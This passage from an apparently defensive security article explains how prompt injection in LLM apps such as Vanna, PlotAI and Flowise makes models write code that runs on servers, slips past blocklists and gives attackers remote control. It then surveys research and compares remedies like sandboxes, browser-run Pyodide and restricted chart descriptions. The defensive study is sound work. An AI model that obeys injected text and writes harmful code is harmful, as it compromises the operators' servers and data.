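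Even a low success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. The lowest success rate Ye and colleagues reported for making an agent leak data was 2%. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. At 0.1% per attempt, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 700 questions, which a script could send in an afternoon.

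This calculation is only a rough guide. A model that refuses one wording may refuse all similar ones, which would help the defender, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal. The 2% figure comes from a different kind of attack, so it is not an estimate for Vanna.

Each operator chose which model to connect to Vanna, which gave its maintainers another reason not to depend on the model. A model can also write harmful code when nobody is attacking it. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* gives both prompt injection and errors in generated code as reasons to isolate that code.

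### Vanna was not alone

Tong Liu's discovery of the Vanna flaw was part of a wider search. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined 11 frameworks with a tool called LLMSmith, which traces chains of calls in source code from the functions developers use to dangerous ones such as `exec`. It found 51 chains, 44 of which could run arbitrary code. Because several chains can belong to one flaw, the paper's final version, presented in October 2024, listed 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed reading and writing files. Developers confirmed 17.

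The researchers then attacked 51 working or supposedly working applications, 24 with source code they could read and 27 without. They first checked whether each one ran code, since a model can produce a plausible result without running anything. They then tried to run a command, contact an outside server, and install a back door. They succeeded against 17 applications, 16 by running code and one by SQL injection. In 14 of these, they gained lasting remote control of the server.

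The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 51 applications, but the researchers had looked for applications likely to contain the flaw, so that rate may not hold for LLM applications in general. Of the 34 applications where the attacks failed, 13 malfunctioned and another ten couldn't run code. Excluding those, the attacks succeeded on 17 of 28. Only two applications resisted because of protection around the code itself, and both ran the code in the user's browser. The study dates from the GPT-3.5 era, so its success rates are out of date, but the vulnerable design it exposed does not depend on a particular model.

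By 2026, enough of these vulnerabilities had been published to test how well AI could repair them. Ma and colleagues assembled LiLCVE, a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in AI software. It contains the 41 that require an LLM in the attack and 75 others, from similar projects, that don't. They tested all 20 combinations of five automated repair systems and four models. To count as a repair, a patch had to block several versions of the attack and keep the software's normal functions working.

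Ma and colleagues tested patches by replaying fixed malicious outputs instead of querying a live model, so a patch passed only if the software stayed safe after the model had been manipulated. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws, about 11 percentage points below their rate for the other 75. Depending on the repair system, 27% to 44% of failed attempts kept the feature working but left the attack possible, while 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke the feature.

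Flaws like Vanna's, in which software runs generated code or expressions, were easier to repair. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 15 of 20. Ma and colleagues suggest that a call such as `exec` gives the repair system an obvious place to make the fix. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what current systems can do.

Some maintainers have chosen not to attempt a fix. PlotAI, a charting library from the company MLJAR, also ran model-written Python without checking it. CERT Polska (2025), the Polish team that coordinated the disclosure of this flaw (CVE-2025-1497), reported that MLJAR had commented out the vulnerable line so that Python ignores it. Anyone who wants to use the library has to restore the line and accept the risk. As of March 2025, MLJAR did not plan to release a patch.

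This response is crude, but it is safer than Vanna's hardening guide for someone who never reads the documentation, because PlotAI can't run the dangerous code until the user makes a deliberate change. Vanna's users had to make a change to stop the code from running. The drawback is that MLJAR's charting library doesn't draw charts until the user edits it.

Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building LLM applications, did try to check the code. Its CSV Agent has an LLM write Python to answer questions about a table of data. Rapid7 describes an early flaw in this agent, fixed in version 3.1.0, as a lack of proper sandboxing. Researchers found another way to run malicious code in version 3.1.1, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026). By then Flowise checked generated code against a blocklist of forbidden items, but an injected question could make the model write a harmful script that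 passed. The attacker didn't need to log in. GitHub, which issued the CVE entry, scored the flaw 9.5 under CVSS 4.0.

Two accounts of the Flowise flaw differ over its cause, as accounts of the Vanna flaw do. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it to insufficient cleaning of the text that goes into the prompt. NIST's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026) attributes it to the bypassed blocklist and the lack of a sandbox. Zero Day Initiative, a bug-reporting programme, told Flowise about the flaw on 23 April, and Flowise fixed it in version 3.1.3.

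### Screening the question or the code

Developers have five main remedies to choose from. The table compares them for an application like Vanna.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection detector | Many attacks with familiar wording | New wording, and harmful code written by mistake | An extra check on every question, and some false alarms |
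| Filter on generated code | Operations the filter recognises | Operations it misses | Constant upkeep, and some harmless code refused |
| Container or virtual machine without secrets or network access | Theft of passwords and access to other machines | Flaws in the sandbox, and false charts | Computing time and engineering work |
| Pyodide in the user's browser | Running generated code on the server | Harm within the web page, and false charts | A slow first load, and fewer libraries |
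| Restricted chart description | Running generated code anywhere | False or misleading charts | Only the chart types the developer has built |

None of them replaces limited database permissions as a protection against harmful SQL.

An injection detector is usually a second model that looks for hostile instructions in the input. It is easy to add to an existing application and can alert an operator to an attempted attack. But many questions can lead a model to write the same code, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a detector cannot cover every wording. For Vanna, it would also have to examine column names and saved examples.

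An application can filter the generated code before running it, but Python offers many ways to perform the same operation, and the libraries needed for a chart add more. NVIDIA considers such filters rarely sufficient. The library PandasAI went beyond a simple blocklist by restricting the functions available to generated code, but Liu and colleagues still escaped its restrictions. VulnCheck's *Flowise before 3.1.3 Sandbox Escape via Pandas Methods* records another gap in Flowise's validator and classes it as an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. Developers can close each gap after someone finds it, but an attacker can still use any one that remains open.

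Filters can also reject harmless code. Ma and colleagues describe an AI-written patch for LlamaIndex, a framework for LLM applications, that searched generated SQL for the name of a dangerous command. It blocked the command but also refused ordinary queries in which a name contained the same word. The developers' own patch used a control built into the database to deny the action, however the query was worded. A filter is still useful for catching mistakes early, but an application should not rely on it alone to protect a server from generated code.

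### Isolating the code on the server

A container gives a program its own view of the files and network while sharing the operating system's core with other programs. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system, which generally makes it harder to escape but uses more computing resources. Either can serve as a sandbox for code that draws charts.

For Vanna, the sandbox would receive only the generated code and the table of results, and would have no access to passwords, keys or the network. It would return the chart as data, and the application would then delete the sandbox. The sandbox would also need limits on time and memory, because code that never finishes can tie up a server even if it steals nothing.

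With the network cut off, injected code could still read the table, but it could only output the data in the chart. The person who asked the question would normally see the table anyway, so the attacker would gain very little. Cutting off the network also blocks the usual way of gaining lasting control, in which code on the server opens a connection back to the attacker.

This protection fails if the sandbox itself has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues found no exploitable chain in Auto-GPT, an early AI agent that ran Python in containers, but other researchers had already found a way to escape the containers. Starting a container for each piece of code also slowed Auto-GPT considerably. NVIDIA considers small virtual machines more robust than filters, but says they need a lot of computing power and engineering work. A company can rent sandboxes from a cloud provider instead, but it would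 then send its query results to another company, which some Vanna users might not accept.

### Why Pyodide is safer in a browser

Pyodide is a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers can run. In NVIDIA's design, the server asks the model for Plotly code but never runs it. It sends the code to the user in a web page, and the user's browser runs it in Pyodide and draws the chart. NVIDIA's example reads the chart from a variable named `fig`, as Vanna does, so Vanna's instructions to the model would need little change.

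The protection comes mainly from the browser. Pyodide lets Python code call the JavaScript around it, but in a browser that JavaScript runs as part of a web page, and browsers stop web pages from freely reading the user's files or starting programs. An attacker who typed a hostile question would run the resulting code in their own browser, where it couldn't access the server's files or environment variables.

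On a server, Pyodide usually runs inside Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. JavaScript there can open files and start other programs. INCIBE, a Spanish government cybersecurity institute, describes a Flowise flaw in which Pyodide's default bridge to JavaScript let Python code do the same. Pyodide therefore did not stop the attack, and on a server it needs a further sandbox.

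Running the code in a browser still carries some risk. If hostile text reached the prompt through a saved example or a column name, the resulting code could run in an innocent user's browser, where it might read whatever the page can read or send requests in that user's name. A developer can reduce this risk by running Pyodide in an isolated frame, which the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page.

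Running the code in the browser has modest practical drawbacks for an internal web page. The browser has to download Python and the charting libraries, which can make the first chart very slow to appear, and Pyodide does not support every library. But the company needs less computing power on its server. The approach doesn't suit a Slack bot, which posts its answer in a chat and has no page of its own in which to run the code.

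### Drawing the chart without generated code

For most business charts, the model doesn't need to write a program. It can choose from a short list of options, and code written in advance by the developer can do the drawing. When a manager asks for "sales by month", the query returns a table with columns named `month` and `total`. The model could then reply with this description:

```json
{"type": "bar", "x": "month", "y": "total", "title": "Sales by month"}
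```

The application checks the description before using it. The chart type must be on a list of allowed types, such as bar, line and scatter, and both column names must exist in the table. The title must be plain text below a certain length. If the reply contains any other field or is otherwise invalid, the application rejects it and draws a default chart. Otherwise the fixed code takes the twelve months and totals from the table and draws twelve bars.

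If the manager's question contained JFrog's instruction to start every answer with a line of Python, and the model obeyed, its reply would no longer be a valid description and the application would reject it. If the model put the line in the title instead, the application would display it above the bars as text without running it. The attacker could still make the model choose the wrong column or write a misleading title, but could not use either to read a file.

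This only works if the application treats every field as data. Ma and colleagues cite a flaw in Langroid, another framework for LLM applications. The model filled in a structured query plan, but the software evaluated the expression in one field as code, which let an attacker run commands. A chart description with a field for custom formulas could create the same problem, and a title that the page treated as HTML could let an attacker run a script in the browser.

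The main drawback is inflexibility, because a developer has to write and maintain the drawing code for each type of chart. That seems a reasonable limit for a page that shows managers their monthly sales. An analyst who needs something more elaborate can still ask for model-written code and run it in a sandbox with no secrets or network access.
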